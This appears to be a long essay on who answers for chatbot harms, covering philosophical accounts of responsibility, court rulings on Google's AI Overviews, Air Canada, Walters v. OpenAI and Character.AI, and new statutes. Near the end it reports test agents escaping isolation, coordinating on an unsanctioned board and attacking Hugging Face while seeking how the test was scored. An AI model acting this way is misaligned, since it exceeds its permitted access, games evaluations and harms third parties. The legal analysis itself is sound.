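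Elish doesn't claim that operators always take the blame. In the 1980s a radiation machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses in six known accidents, and a New York Times headline blamed a computer mistake. The technicians couldn't have known about the malfunction, and by the time the press reported it, months of inquiries had already found the manufacturer at fault.

A more basic difficulty is that we can't say blame has landed on the wrong person unless we already know who deserves it, and we can't settle that with the crumple zone idea. The Air France pilots had limited control, but they had enough height and time to recover. Elon Musk had a reason to protect xAI when he blamed users for Grok's sexualised images, but the users who asked for those images did deserve blame. Elish's concept is most useful as a warning to look beyond the nearest person before deciding who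 is to blame.

A recent critic, writing on AIhub, adds that people near an automated system prevent most failures by continually correcting it, and that the system then gets the credit for being reliable. Chatbot users do this too. Whenever a user avoids harm by noticing and ignoring a wrong answer, the chatbot looks a little safer than it is.

### Meaningful human control

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven ask how designers could prevent a responsibility gap. They take the phrase "meaningful human control" from the debate over autonomous weapons, and argue that having a person involved is not enough, because someone who presses a button whenever a light comes on has very little control over an attack. They instead propose two conditions for meaningful control.

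The first, tracking, requires a system to respond to the relevant human reasons and to the relevant facts. They illustrate it with a program that seemed to distinguish wolves from huskies but was detecting snow in the background. It gave good results until someone showed it a husky in the snow. A chatbot that recommends insulin without asking about earlier injections also fails to respond to a relevant fact.

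The second condition, tracing, requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to understand both what it can do and that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe how this can fail when a weapon's programmers know its limits but think the commanders are responsible, while the commanders accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon.

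Developers of consumer chatbots measure how often their models fail, but they can disown responsibility for the answers because their terms leave it to users to evaluate them. Users accept that responsibility without knowing the failure rates.

The account's main weakness is that it leaves the hardest questions open, including how reliably a system must track the facts and whose reasons it should respond to. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say only that people may need to set a reasonable threshold for reliability, but people disagree about what is reasonable for a chatbot. The laws of war provide an answer about whose reasons count for weapons, but a general chatbot has to handle questions about insulin, homework and grief. Veluwenkamp (2022), in *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, also finds the idea ambiguous and tries to clarify it.

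Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven acknowledge that control doesn't guarantee good behaviour either. A commander who knowingly uses a weapon that can't obey the laws of war has meaningful control over it and is culpable for what it does. By the same reasoning, a company that knowingly released a dangerous chatbot could not claim a responsibility gap.

### Who can prevent the harm most cheaply?

An economic argument avoids most of these difficulties because it settles who should pay without deciding who deserves blame. It places the loss on whoever can avoid it most cheaply, because that party will then take precautions whenever they cost less than the harm. Legal scholars associate this idea with Guido Calabresi, who called that party the cheapest cost avoider. Cooper and colleagues make a related case for strict liability, which makes a party pay for a harm even if nobody proves it was at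 fault. They would impose it on whoever is best placed to prevent the harm, so that victims no longer bear the "bad luck".

The company is not always the party that can prevent the harm most cheaply. Suppose a pharmacy's chatbot answers 100,000 questions about insulin a year, and 100 of the answers lead to injuries that cost $5,000 each. Now suppose 100,000 shop owners ask a general chatbot to write an advertisement, and 1,000 of the advertisements give the wrong opening hours, which costs each of those shops $100. These figures are invented.

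| Who acts | Precaution | Total cost | Harms prevented | Cost per harm prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pharmacy | Make the chatbot ask about the last injection | $50,000 | 80 | $625 |
| Parents | Look up every answer, at $2 of their time | $200,000 | 30 | $6,667 |
| Chatbot company | Confirm the hours with each shop, at $1 each | $100,000 | 900 | $111 |
| Shop owners | Read the advertisement first, at 10 cents of their time | $10,000 | 900 | $11 |

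The pharmacy can prevent a $5,000 injury for $625. Parents would spend more than $5,000 for each injury they prevented, because they would check 100,000 answers and still miss most of the bad ones, so the pharmacy should pay for the injuries. With the advertisements, the company would spend $111 to prevent a $100 loss to a shop. The shop's owner can prevent the same loss for $11, so the owner should bear it.

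The cases differ because shop owners know that their opening hours matter, whereas a parent may not realise that the last injection does. The pharmacy can fix that by asking one question, but the developer might be able to fix it more cheaply. If 100 pharmacies rented the same model and each spent $50,000, the total would be $5 million. If the developer could retrain the model for $1 million, the developer would be the cheapest avoider.

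In practice the numbers are hard to get, and companies hold most of them. Strict liability could also lead a company that charges nothing for its answers to stop answering medical questions, because it would have to pay for every injury, even if the answers do more good than harm. People with no doctor to ask would lose the most.

The argument also can't show that anyone did wrong. If a company was the cheapest avoider, that is a good reason to make it pay for the harm, but not to condemn it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven point out that strict liability requires only a fairly simple kind of causal control, while criminal responsibility usually requires knowledge and intention as well.

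### The case for making users answer

Users choose what to ask and can check the answer before acting on it, and companies warn them about errors. How much these facts count against a user depends on the request.

The prompt matters most when the user wants something misleading or harmful. *The Ethics of Prompt Engineering* (Germani and Spitale, 2026) describes a user who tells a model to "demonstrate" that a treatment works and then presents the result as an objective summary of the evidence. This user shares the blame for misleading people, even if the model invented the references. A parent who asks in good faith what to do about high blood sugar has done nothing comparable. To word the question better, the parent would have needed to know what to mention.

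Warnings transfer less responsibility to users than companies might hope. Matthias argues that a manual gives the operator control because it describes what the machine will do. A notice that a chatbot can make mistakes doesn't help the user predict when it will make them. A specific warning not to rely on the chatbot for insulin doses would be fairer grounds for blaming someone who ignored it.

Germani and Spitale want users to verify claims against primary sources. But they accept that people who know little about AI or about finding information may be unable to tell whether their checks have worked, and that more of the burden then falls on the system's design. The experiments on how well the public uses medical chatbots support this concession. It is fair to expect a shop owner to check opening hours, but much less reasonable to expect a parent to check a dose.

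*Towards Requirements Engineering for GenAI-Enabled Software* (2025) discusses "proxy gaps", which arise when a generative model acts on a person's behalf with some autonomy, so that the person understands and controls less of what happens. Someone whose AI agent emails a false accusation is less to blame than someone who wrote it themselves, but they are still responsible for choosing to let the agent send emails they hadn't read.

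### The case for making operators answer

A company that runs its own chatbot has at least some of the control and knowledge that its users lack. It decides which questions the chatbot takes and how many errors to tolerate. A parent using the chatbot sees one plausible answer, but the company can examine a thousand, discover that a third of them lack an essential warning, and change its policy.

The company's profits are a weaker reason to blame it. Making money is not a fault, and users benefit too, often without paying. But if a company saves money by not employing reviewers, it is fair to ask it to pay for some of the errors they would have caught. Nissenbaum complained in 1996 that software companies claimed strong property rights over their products while denying liability for them, and Cooper and colleagues find that this has continued.

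These arguments don't apply equally to everyone. A pharmacy can't retrain a model it rents, so the developer should share the blame for dangerous answers that retraining could have prevented. The developer of a downloadable model can't see how people use it, but is still answerable for how well it tested the model before release. A hobbyist who runs such a model at home is both operator and user, and probably can't see any pattern of harmful outputs either.

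Companies could also make it fairer to hold users responsible. *The Ethics of Generative AI* (2025) suggests that systems could disclose the assumptions behind their outputs. An answer that began "This assumes your child has had no insulin in the past few hours" would tell the parent what to check. If the parent ignored such a clear statement, the case for blaming the company would be much weaker. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven go further and argue that designers are obliged not to make such checks unduly difficult.

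### People who agreed to nothing

None of the arguments for holding users responsible applies to third parties. Rafael Nadal didn't ask Apple to summarise the news about him, and a woman whose photograph someone edits with Grok has seen no warning and had no chance to check the result. A user and a company can try to divide the risk between them, for example through the price or the terms, but neither has much reason to consider a stranger's losses. This strengthens the case for making the company pay for harm to strangers even without proof of fault.

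The user may also bear some responsibility to the third party. A man who reads a chatbot's false claim that his neighbour is a criminal does little harm, but if he posts it online, he has chosen to spread an accusation that he could have checked first. Users of Apple's summaries made no such choice, because the phone displayed the false headline without anyone asking for that particular summary, so only the company was to blame.

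One party's blame doesn't reduce another's. A user who asks Grok for a sexualised picture of a real woman deserves blame, but that doesn't lessen xAI's blame for letting Grok make it. Germani and Spitale likewise write that spreading responsibility across several parties doesn't dilute it.

The diabetic child is a third party too. Whatever terms the parent accepted, the child, who gets the injection, accepted nothing.

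## Whose words are a chatbot's, according to the courts?

On 28 May 2026, LG München I (2026), one of Munich's two regional courts, ordered Google to stop spreading false claims about two German publishers. The AI Overviews above Google's search results had generated the claims without a human author, so the court had to decide whose words they were. Courts elsewhere have faced similar questions about an airline's chatbot and a teenager's AI companion, and their answers differ.

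### What Google's software wrote about two publishers

The larger publisher, which owns the other as a subsidiary, has 12 brands and sells their books and magazines through an online shop, Verlagshaus24. When someone typed the shop's name into Google, autocomplete suggested adding "Betrugsmasche", German for a scam. On 20 January 2026, a search with both terms produced an Overview that began with "Yes" and described the shop as known for dubious business practices. It also accused the shop of luring customers into subscriptions, demanding money from people who had already paid, and often changing its name to be harder to identify. It then advised readers not to pay unjustified bills and to find a specialised lawyer. A search six days later produced similar accusations in different words.

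The software had apparently confused the publishers with other companies. The first source in both Overviews was a law firm's warning that did not mention the publishers. According to PPC Land, the German publishers' and booksellers' association stated in an affidavit that the publishers had no connection with the companies named in the Overviews. Google pointed to genuine online complaints about the shop's unfulfilled subscriptions and unfriendly service, but these did not show that the shop tricked people into subscribing.

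The publishers' lawyers sent Google a letter on 2 February, with a copy by email. Google replied the same day that it could not process complaints sent to that email address and referred them to an online form, which they filled in. A search on 10 February still produced a similar text, and on 24 February Google asked for more information. Later Overviews included a warning not to confuse the publisher with the dubious company. Google's software could evidently distinguish the two, but Google credited the change to a machine-learning update, not to anyone who had dealt with the complaint.

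### Why the court treated the text as Google's own

German courts have long been lenient with search engines. Vetrugno explains in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* that German law distinguishes direct interferers, who cause a violation themselves, from indirect ones, who only contribute to it. A search engine that lists other people's web pages is an indirect interferer and has to act only after somebody points out an obvious violation. Google argued that the same rule covered AI Overviews, and that the violation was not obvious because Google could not know whether the publishers had ties to the other companies.

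The court held that Google was a direct interferer. The Overviews answered the question with a "Yes", arranged the material under new headings and gave advice, all in their own words, rather than simply listing pages. Above all, they contained claims that appeared on none of the linked pages. Google was responsible for the result because it had introduced the AI and only it could influence the algorithms.

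The invented claims are a better reason than the new wording to treat a summary as the company's own words. *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026), by the German law firm Grünecker, points out that search engines have always ranked and organised information automatically, and doubts that putting it into sentences should be enough to make it the company's own. That objection is somewhat persuasive when a summary faithfully repeats what a website says, but much less so when the software invents a connection between two companies, because no website made that claim.

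The court also explained why the earlier leniency should not extend to Overviews. Germany's Federal Court of Justice had protected search engines partly because people cannot use the internet without them, and partly because a search company cannot investigate pages whose authors it doesn't know. But people can search without an AI summary, and Google can compare a summary with the pages behind it without contacting anyone. At the hearing, Google argued that liability would make it impossible to use AI in search, but it offered no evidence.

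Under Google's preferred rule, the publishers might have had nobody to sue, because the websites had never accused them of anything and Google would have had to act only if the falsehood was obvious. The court was right that this would leave a gap in the protection of people's reputations. False connections between companies are rarely obvious to an outsider, and language models are good at making them sound plausible.

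None of this requires Google to have a person read each Overview. The court mentioned "control mechanisms", which could be software. It also left open whether Google has to check a statement only after someone complains, because these publishers had complained through two channels. It rejected Google's argument that it only has to act on obvious violations. Grünecker thinks this duty to investigate complaints may matter more to search companies than whose words the Overviews are.

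### Why the links did not protect Google

Google argued that sensible users can see from the links that an Overview relies on other people's pages, and that they know not to trust AI blindly. The court accepted that users might be able to check. But a speaker is normally liable for a false statement even if the listener could have disproved it with more research.

The court compared an Overview with the front page of a newspaper. Many people read only the front page, so German courts can hold a newspaper liable for a false statement there even if the article inside corrects it. The Overview likewise made complete sense on its own, and its text did not indicate that it might be unreliable. The court added that if users had to check every link, the feature would lose much of the usefulness Google claimed for it.

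A company might respond by putting a prominent warning in every answer. That would weaken only one of the court's reasons, since a warning doesn't change who made the statement. The publishers would also gain little from a warning because they are third parties.

Google's freedom of expression defence also had little success. The court classed the accusation of dubious practices as an opinion, which German law protects even when it is unreasonable. But this opinion rested on an invented connection and expressed nobody's conviction, because an algorithm had produced it. So although the court attributed the words to Google in the publishers' claim, it gave them little protection as an opinion and treated the Overview mainly as part of Google's business.

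### An interim order, with an appeal announced

The ruling is an interim injunction, which a court grants quickly to stop a harm before a full trial. The publishers won most of what they asked for, but two claims failed, including one that the Overview wrongly linked them to a debt collector. PPC Land explains that the court did not consider this link damaging enough to make Google prove it was true, and the publishers had not proved it was false. Google must pay 80% of the court costs and risks a fine of up to €250,000 for each repetition.

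The publishers did not have to show that Google had been careless, because German law allows an injunction without fault. They would normally have to prove fault to get compensation, so the ruling does not show that a German court would make Google pay for the damage an Overview causes.

*German court holds Google liable for fake AI answers* (Connor, 2026) reports that Google told reporters it would appeal. The Decoder's *Google appeals ruling that made it directly liable for AI-generated search overview* reports that Google said the case concerned "specific and narrow errors", not the basic way Overviews display web content. A copy of the LG München I judgment from the Bavarian state's database, dated late August, lists no appeal proceedings, but that is weak evidence about whether Google filed an appeal. No appeal decision seems to be public. German law does not allow interim injunction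 cases to reach the Federal Court of Justice, so even an appeal would not settle the question nationwide.

### Other German courts

Four days after the Munich ruling, a Berlin regional court took nearly the opposite view. It rejected trademark and unfair competition claims over Google's AI summaries, Grünecker reports, because users understand them as summaries of other people's websites and Google only supplies the technical framework. The rulings do not directly contradict each other because the courts applied different laws, and a company that fails to show that a summary is advertising can still show that it is defamatory. But the courts disagree about what an ordinary user thinks an AI summary is.

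In September a regional court in Aachen followed the Munich court. Pfitzer (2026), in *Google haftet für den KI-Modus*, describes the case of a doctor who had recently left his post as a professor at a university hospital. Google's AI Mode, which writes longer answers than an Overview, attributed to him a suspension from work, a criminal conviction and several employment lawsuits, all of which concerned another former professor. The doctor complained on 28 August, the day he found out, and Google told him it would not act. A lawyer's letter on 15 September also failed. The court prohibited the statements on 24 September.

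The Aachen court thought Google could easily have checked the statements. It wrote that if Google had put the doctor's objections to its own AI, Google would have found that the statements were false. Software may be able to correct its own mistake this way because a complaint often supplies the fact that was missing, as a mention of the last injection did in the insulin study.

Vetrugno sees the German courts converging on the view that companies are responsible for what their AI systems produce. He cites a Hamburg ruling on a claim a chatbot made up, and decisions from Frankfurt and Hamm under competition law. The trend is real, but he overstates it. He does not discuss the Berlin decision, and PPC Land notes that the Frankfurt court accepted liability only in principle and dismissed the case because the AI Overview was not false. The Hamm court allowed an appeal to the Federal Court of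 Justice, so that case may be the first to produce a ruling that lower courts across Germany will follow.

Another Munich chamber held that the operators of a language model are liable for outputs that infringe copyright, although this can change if the user provokes the output (LG München I, 2025). Simple prompts do not count as provocation. The case has gone to a higher court. If the same idea applied to defamation, someone who tricked a chatbot into insulting a neighbour might be liable instead of the company. Google could hardly have used this defence against the publishers, since its own autocomplete had suggested the word "scam".

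### Air Canada and a customer who believed the answer

When Jake Moffatt needed to fly to his grandmother's funeral, Air Canada's chatbot told him he could buy a ticket at the normal price and apply for the reduced bereavement fare afterwards. This was wrong, as another page on the airline's website showed, and Air Canada refused the refund. In February 2024, the Civil Resolution Tribunal of British Columbia ordered the airline to pay him $650.88 in damages, according to CTV News' *Air Canada's chatbot gave a B.C. man the wrong information*.

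Moffatt's claim was for negligent misrepresentation. According to *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (Sookman, 2024), he had to prove that Air Canada owed him a duty of care, that it carelessly gave him false or misleading information, and that he lost money because he reasonably relied on it. The tribunal found that the airline owed him a duty because he was its customer, and that he would not have bought the ticket if he had known the real rule.

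Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called that argument "a remarkable submission". The chatbot was part of Air Canada's website, and a company is responsible for its website whether the words come from a chatbot or an ordinary page.

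The airline also said that Moffatt could have found the right rule elsewhere on the site. The tribunal replied that Air Canada had not explained why customers should have to double-check one part of its website against another. The Munich court gave a similar answer about Google's links. The argument is even stronger against Air Canada, because it had published both versions of its own policy, while Google's links led to other people's pages.

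Moffatt is a weak precedent on AI, though many people cite it as one. Sookman later added that, according to a Canadian legal magazine, Air Canada had not used AI to build the chatbot. The airline gave the tribunal no information about how the chatbot worked. It might have done better if it had shown how it trained and tested the software, or if it had relied on a disclaimer in its terms. The tribunal's decisions also don't bind the courts. AHBL's *Recent Aviation Decisions from the British Columbia Civil Resolution Tribunal* describes it as an online, quasi-judicial body that hears certain claims of up to 5,000 Canadian dollars.

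The basic rule that a company answers for what its chatbot says would probably survive in a higher court. Sookman cites older cases in which judges held companies to what their computers did, including one involving an American insurer whose system had renewed a policy. A business that lets software answer its customers has chosen how to communicate with them, so it shouldn't be able to blame the software for every mistake.

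### Walters and a reader who did not believe it

Mark Walters, an American radio host who campaigns for gun rights, complained of a much more serious falsehood but lost his case. According to Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI, L.L.C* (2025), a journalist named Frederick Riehl was researching a lawsuit brought by a gun-rights group, the Second Amendment Foundation. He pasted parts of the complaint into ChatGPT and got an accurate summary. He then gave it a link to the document, and ChatGPT replied that it could not open links. Riehl kept trying, and eventually ChatGPT produced a summary in which the foundation accused Walters of embezzling its money. The lawsuit had nothing to do with embezzlement or with Walters.

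Riehl knew within an hour and a half that the story was false. According to Goldman's *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, he already had the complaint and a press release about it, and he sat on the foundation's board. Walters sued OpenAI for defamation in Georgia. In May 2025 the court granted OpenAI summary judgment, ruling without a trial because Walters did not have enough evidence to win one.

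The court held that the output was not defamatory because a reasonable reader in Riehl's position could not have taken it as fact. OpenAI's terms and notices warned that ChatGPT makes mistakes. ChatGPT had also told Riehl that it could not open the link and, as AEI notes, that it had no information about the period in which the complaint was filed. These specific warnings support the ruling much better than the general ones. A general warning applies to every answer, so if it were enough by itself, a chatbot could never defame anyone.

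Walters also failed to show that OpenAI was at fault. He argued that OpenAI was negligent to release ChatGPT at all, knowing that it made things up. The court rejected this argument because it would make OpenAI liable for every false statement, no matter how careful the company had been, and Georgia defamation law requires at least negligence. Walters needed evidence of what a careful company would have done differently, and he offered none. OpenAI's expert testified that the company led the industry in reducing such errors.

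No one rebutted that testimony, but it should not be decisive in other cases. American courts have accepted since a 1930s case about tugboats without radios that a whole industry can be careless. A plaintiff's expert might show, for example, that a developer could have stopped its model from summarising documents it could not open, at little expense.

As a well-known commentator on gun rights, Walters also counted as a public figure. He therefore had to meet the stricter standard of "actual malice" by showing that OpenAI knew the statement was false or was aware that it probably was. This standard is almost impossible to meet when no person reviews the output, and no one at OpenAI had seen the statement before Riehl did. The rule exists to protect people who criticise the powerful and get something wrong in good faith. It is not obvious that a company should get the same protection for a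 sentence that nobody there believed or even read.

Finally, Walters admitted that he had suffered no damage. He also had not asked OpenAI to correct the output, a step Georgia law requires before a plaintiff can recover punitive damages.

### Which facts made the difference

Walters lost mainly because Riehl did not believe ChatGPT's statement about him. Moffatt, by contrast, believed Air Canada's chatbot and paid for a ticket. The Munich court asked how an ordinary person would understand the Overview, so nobody had to show that a particular reader was fooled. The publishers also had a better record of complaints than Walters, because they had told Google exactly what was wrong before a similar text appeared again. OpenAI had no reason to look at the statement about Walters until he sued.

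The remedies sought also differed. The publishers wanted Google to stop and did not need to prove fault, whereas Walters had to prove fault to hold OpenAI liable for a statement already made. The cases therefore don't show that German courts hold companies responsible for what their chatbots say and American courts don't. An American company that kept repeating a false accusation after a detailed complaint would find it much harder to argue that it had taken reasonable care.

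Tedone (2026), in *One year on, what Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations*, thinks Walters would probably have struggled in England too. English law requires serious harm to a claimant's reputation, which is hard to show when only one person read the statement and he didn't believe it. But she doubts that courts will keep giving disclaimers so much weight as people come to rely on AI. As chatbots improve, users have more reason to believe them and ignore the disclaimers, so disclaimers should protect companies less.

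Moffatt is the closest of these cases to the parent who asks a pharmacy's chatbot about insulin. Like Moffatt, the parent is a customer who believes the chatbot's answer and acts on it. But the pharmacy's chatbot might run on a developer's model, and the pharmacy could present evidence of careful testing. The tribunal in Moffatt did not have to consider either question.

### Hangzhou and a promise of compensation

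A Chinese court gave the company more credit for its precautions. In June 2025 a user surnamed Liang asked a chatbot about a university and got false information about its campus. When Liang objected, the chatbot insisted that it was right. It promised 100,000 yuan in compensation if it was wrong, and suggested suing in the Hangzhou Internet Court, which specialises in online disputes. Liang sued there for 9,999 yuan.

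The court dismissed the claim. It held that the promise did not bind the company, because an AI system is not a legal person and cannot make a commitment, and the company had not used it to make one. The ruling is compatible with Moffatt, despite the different outcome. An airline installs a chatbot to tell customers about its fares, so a customer can reasonably take the answer as the airline's. Hardly anyone would think that a company had authorised its chatbot to bet 100,000 yuan on a fact about a university.

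The court then asked whether the company was at fault for the false information itself. It applied the ordinary rule that a person is liable for harm caused through their own fault, rather than the strict liability that Chinese law imposes for defective products. The company had to block illegal content, warn users clearly about the limits of AI, and take the usual technical measures to make answers more accurate, but it did not have to guarantee that every answer was right. The court found that the company had done enough, and that Liang had not shown any real loss.

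This approach rewards companies for taking care, which the German injunctions do not directly do. Its weakness is that "usual" measures are whatever the industry already does. Liang, much like Walters, had an unusually weak case on harm, so the ruling is little guide to how a court would treat an equally careful company whose chatbot's answer injured somebody.

### Section 230 and other people's words

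American internet companies have a defence that neither Google nor Air Canada could use in these cases. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that comes from "another information content provider". If someone posts a lie about a neighbour on Facebook, the neighbour can sue the poster but generally not Facebook, even if Facebook knew about the lie and left it up.

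The protection depends on the words coming from somebody else. The statute defines a content provider as anyone responsible, "in whole or in part", for creating or developing the information, so a service can lose its protection if it helped make the content unlawful. In 2008 a federal appeals court applied this to Roommates.com, a website that required people looking for housing to answer questions about their sex and sexual orientation. The court held that the site had helped develop the allegedly discriminatory content and could not blame it all on its users.

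Generated text fits this scheme poorly. Riehl did not write that Walters was an embezzler, and as far as anyone knows, neither did anyone whose work was in ChatGPT's training data. If no other person provided the accusation, OpenAI's software is the only source left. Justice Neil Gorsuch made a similar point during oral argument at the Supreme Court in 2023, though not in a ruling. He suggested that AI that generates content goes beyond selecting other people's content and might not be protected.

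Companies can still make a respectable argument for protection. A model learns from other people's text and writes only in response to a user's prompt. The practical reason for Section 230 also seems to apply, because a company can't read every answer its chatbot gives, just as Facebook can't read every post. But a developer has much more control over what its model writes than Facebook has over what its users post, because the developer decides how to train the model and how many errors to accept before releasing it.

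The argument for protection is much stronger for some outputs than for others:

| Output | Who supplied the harmful part | Fit with Section 230 |
|---|---|---|
| An exact quotation from a customer's review | The customer | Good |
| A faithful summary of a false news story | Mostly the newspaper | Arguable |
| A polished version of a lie that the user typed in | Mostly the user | Arguable |
| A sexualised edit of a photograph, made at a user's request | The user and the company's software | Poor |
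| An accusation found in no source and no prompt | The company's software | Very poor |

The Munich court's most important distinction matches the one in the last row, although the court was applying German law. Neither the ruling in Walters nor the main ruling in the Character.AI case relied on Section 230. Walters also shows that losing Section 230's protection would not make a company liable for everything its chatbot writes, because the injured person would still have to prove a claim.

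### Garcia and the chatbot as a product

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversations with chatbot companions on Character.AI. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the app's developer, Character Technologies, along with its founders and Google. She alleged that the app had drawn him into an emotionally and sexually abusive relationship with a chatbot, and that the app's design was dangerous for children.

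Garcia treated the app as a defective product, like a car with bad brakes, so she did not have to show that the chatbot had defamed anyone or given false information. A manufacturer can be liable for a defective product even if the injured person cannot show exactly who was careless. Character Technologies replied that the First Amendment barred the claims because the chatbot's messages were speech.

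In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway allowed most of the case to continue. She held that the app was a product for Garcia's claims about its design, such as its lack of proper age checks, but not for claims about the ideas expressed in it. She ruled that the company could argue that its users had a right to receive speech, but she was "not prepared to hold that Character A.I.'s output is speech" at that stage. She also let claims against Google continue, partly because Garcia alleged that Google had contributed technology to the app.

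The distinction between design and ideas is sensible but hard to apply to a language model. An age check is clearly part of the design. A chatbot's tendency to tell lonely teenagers that it loves them comes from its training, which is a design decision, but the teenagers encounter it only as words. A full trial might have forced the court to define the boundary between design and ideas.

In January 2026, before any trial, Character Technologies and Google agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families on undisclosed terms. Conway had assumed that Garcia's allegations were true, as a judge must when a defendant asks to dismiss a case. No judge or jury has decided whether they were true, whether the app was defective or whether it caused Sewell's death. Her ruling does not bind other judges, but lawyers can cite it in later cases. The parents in the Raine case have also brought product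 liability claims.

### What the states allege against OpenAI

States have also begun to sue. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and the attorneys general of eight other states followed on 14 October. Tech Policy Press reported that they accuse the company of presenting ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. According to the complaints, the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI answered that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wanted to work with the states on industry-wide policies.

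The accusation about safety depends little on whose words a chatbot's are. If OpenAI told parents that ChatGPT was safe for their children, people at OpenAI chose those words, so users' prompts and Section 230 matter little. The states would still need to show that the company's statements were misleading. Examples of harmful answers would help, but any product with more than a billion users will produce some terrible ones. Better evidence would be how often they occur and what OpenAI knew about their frequency.

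These are only allegations so far, but they have some practical importance because a state has investigators and can sue on behalf of the public, whereas a family has to show that a chatbot caused a particular death.

### Agents, and who gains access to a computer

When an AI agent acts for someone, courts have to decide whose action it was. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American hacking law, applies to anyone who intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation. In August 2026 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, ruled that under this law the one who gains access is a person, not an AI agent. The ruling rules out Air Canada's argument that software is responsible for its own actions, but it doesn't settle which person gained access.

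Suppose a customer tells an agent to log in to an online shop that bans agents and buy a kettle. If the customer is the one gaining access, they are using their own account, which the shop allowed them to open. If the company that runs the agent is the one gaining access, the customer's permission may not be enough. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), the Ninth Circuit held that a company broke the hacking law when it kept using Facebook accounts after Facebook had told it to stop, even though the accounts' owners had consented.

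The best answer probably depends on who chose to do what the shop objects to. A customer who knowingly sends an agent past a ban has made that choice. But if the customer asked only for a kettle, and the company designed the agent to disguise itself as an ordinary browser, the company made the choice. Cases where the agent finds a way in that neither had in mind are harder, because the law requires the access to be intentional.

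In a similar incident in July 2026, this time with no customer involved, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while the company was testing their hacking abilities. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and about 700 had joined the attack. They seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test was scored.

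California sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that the agents' attack on Hugging Face was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times. OpenAI had called the break-in a "warning shot". Under the state's theory, California does not have to show that anyone at OpenAI wanted the attack, only that a careful company would have expected something like it and prevented it. Walters raised the same question about ChatGPT's release but had no evidence to answer it.

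OpenAI cannot rely on most of the defences in the other cases. No user wrote a misleading prompt or ignored a warning, and Hugging Face had not accepted the risks of OpenAI's test. OpenAI chose the models, the task and the barriers around them. The case also complicates the idea that testing before release protects the public, because the test itself caused the harm.

### The main cases compared

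| Case | Harmed party | Defendant's main argument | Result | Legal weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Munich, AI Overviews (2026) | Two publishers, as third parties | Overviews are search results, and users can check the links | Injunction against Google on most claims | Interim ruling by a regional court; Google announced an appeal |
| Berlin, AI summaries (2026) | A party alleging trademark and competition violations | Google is only an intermediary | Claims rejected | Regional court, under different laws from Munich |
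| *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) | A customer who relied on the answer | The airline is not liable for its chatbot, and the correct rule was on its website | $650.88 in damages | Small-claims tribunal; does not bind courts |
| *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025) | A radio host, as a third party | No reasonable reader would have believed it, and OpenAI took care | OpenAI won without a trial | State trial court; persuasive at most elsewhere |
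| Hangzhou, promised compensation | A user who got false information | The company made no promise and took proper precautions | Claim dismissed | Chinese trial court; requires fault |
| *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025) | A teenage user and his family | The chatbot's output is protected speech | Most claims survived, then the parties settled | Preliminary ruling; no finding on the facts |
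| Florida and eight other states v. OpenAI (2026) | Users, especially children, and people harmed by users | OpenAI has built strong protections | Pending | Allegations only |
| California v. OpenAI (2026) | Hugging Face, as a third party | No ruling on any defence yet | Pending | Allegations only |

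## What do statutes and contracts say about who answers?

The judges in these cases mostly applied rules that predate chatbots. Legislators have since written new ones, which can require a human reviewer, make a company pay for harm, or ban a use. Most of these laws are very recent, and the EU has postponed the one that requires human oversight. Companies also use contracts to pass the risk to customers and users.

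| Rule | What it does | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| China's interim measures on generative AI | Treat the provider as the producer of the content | 15 August 2023 |
| California's AB 316 | Removes the defence that an AI acted autonomously | 1 January 2026 |
| California's SB 243 | Sets safety duties for companion chatbots | 1 January 2026 |
| EU AI Act, Article 50(4) | Requires a label on some published AI text unless a person has reviewed it | 2 August 2026 |
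| EU AI Act, nudification ban | Bans AI systems that make sexual images of people without consent | 2 December 2026 |
| EU Product Liability Directive | Makes manufacturers of defective software pay without proof of fault | Products marketed after 9 December 2026 |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Requires human oversight of high-risk systems | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |

### Requiring a reviewer

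Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that a person can oversee them in use. The overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, disregard an output and stop the system. The article also lists automation bias as something the overseer should watch for. Another article requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with suitable training and authority.

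This is weaker than human review, because in most cases nobody has to read each output. The main exception is software that identifies people remotely, for example by their faces, where two people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

The duty is also narrow, because a system counts as high-risk mainly for its intended purpose. The European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act* lists uses such as hiring, education, essential services and law enforcement, along with AI covered by EU product safety laws. A general chatbot that happens to answer a question about insulin usually falls into neither group.

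The first of these duties was due to start on 2 August 2026. Nine days earlier, the EU published an amendment, the Digital Omnibus, that gave companies up to 16 more months, according to ComplexDiscovery's *EU rewrites the AI Act's clock and bans nudification tools* (2026). Companies now have until December 2027 for the listed uses and August 2028 for the regulated products. Because reviewers often miss errors, companies could use the extra time to test whether their overseers can catch them.

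Article 50(4) of the EU AI Act covers AI-generated text that an organisation publishes to inform the public on matters of public interest. These include politics, public health and consumer safety, according to Stephenson Harwood's *EU AI Act update*. The organisation must disclose that AI produced the text unless the text has gone through human review or editorial control and someone takes editorial responsibility for it, as Paul Weiss' *EU finalises transparency rules for AI generated content* explains.

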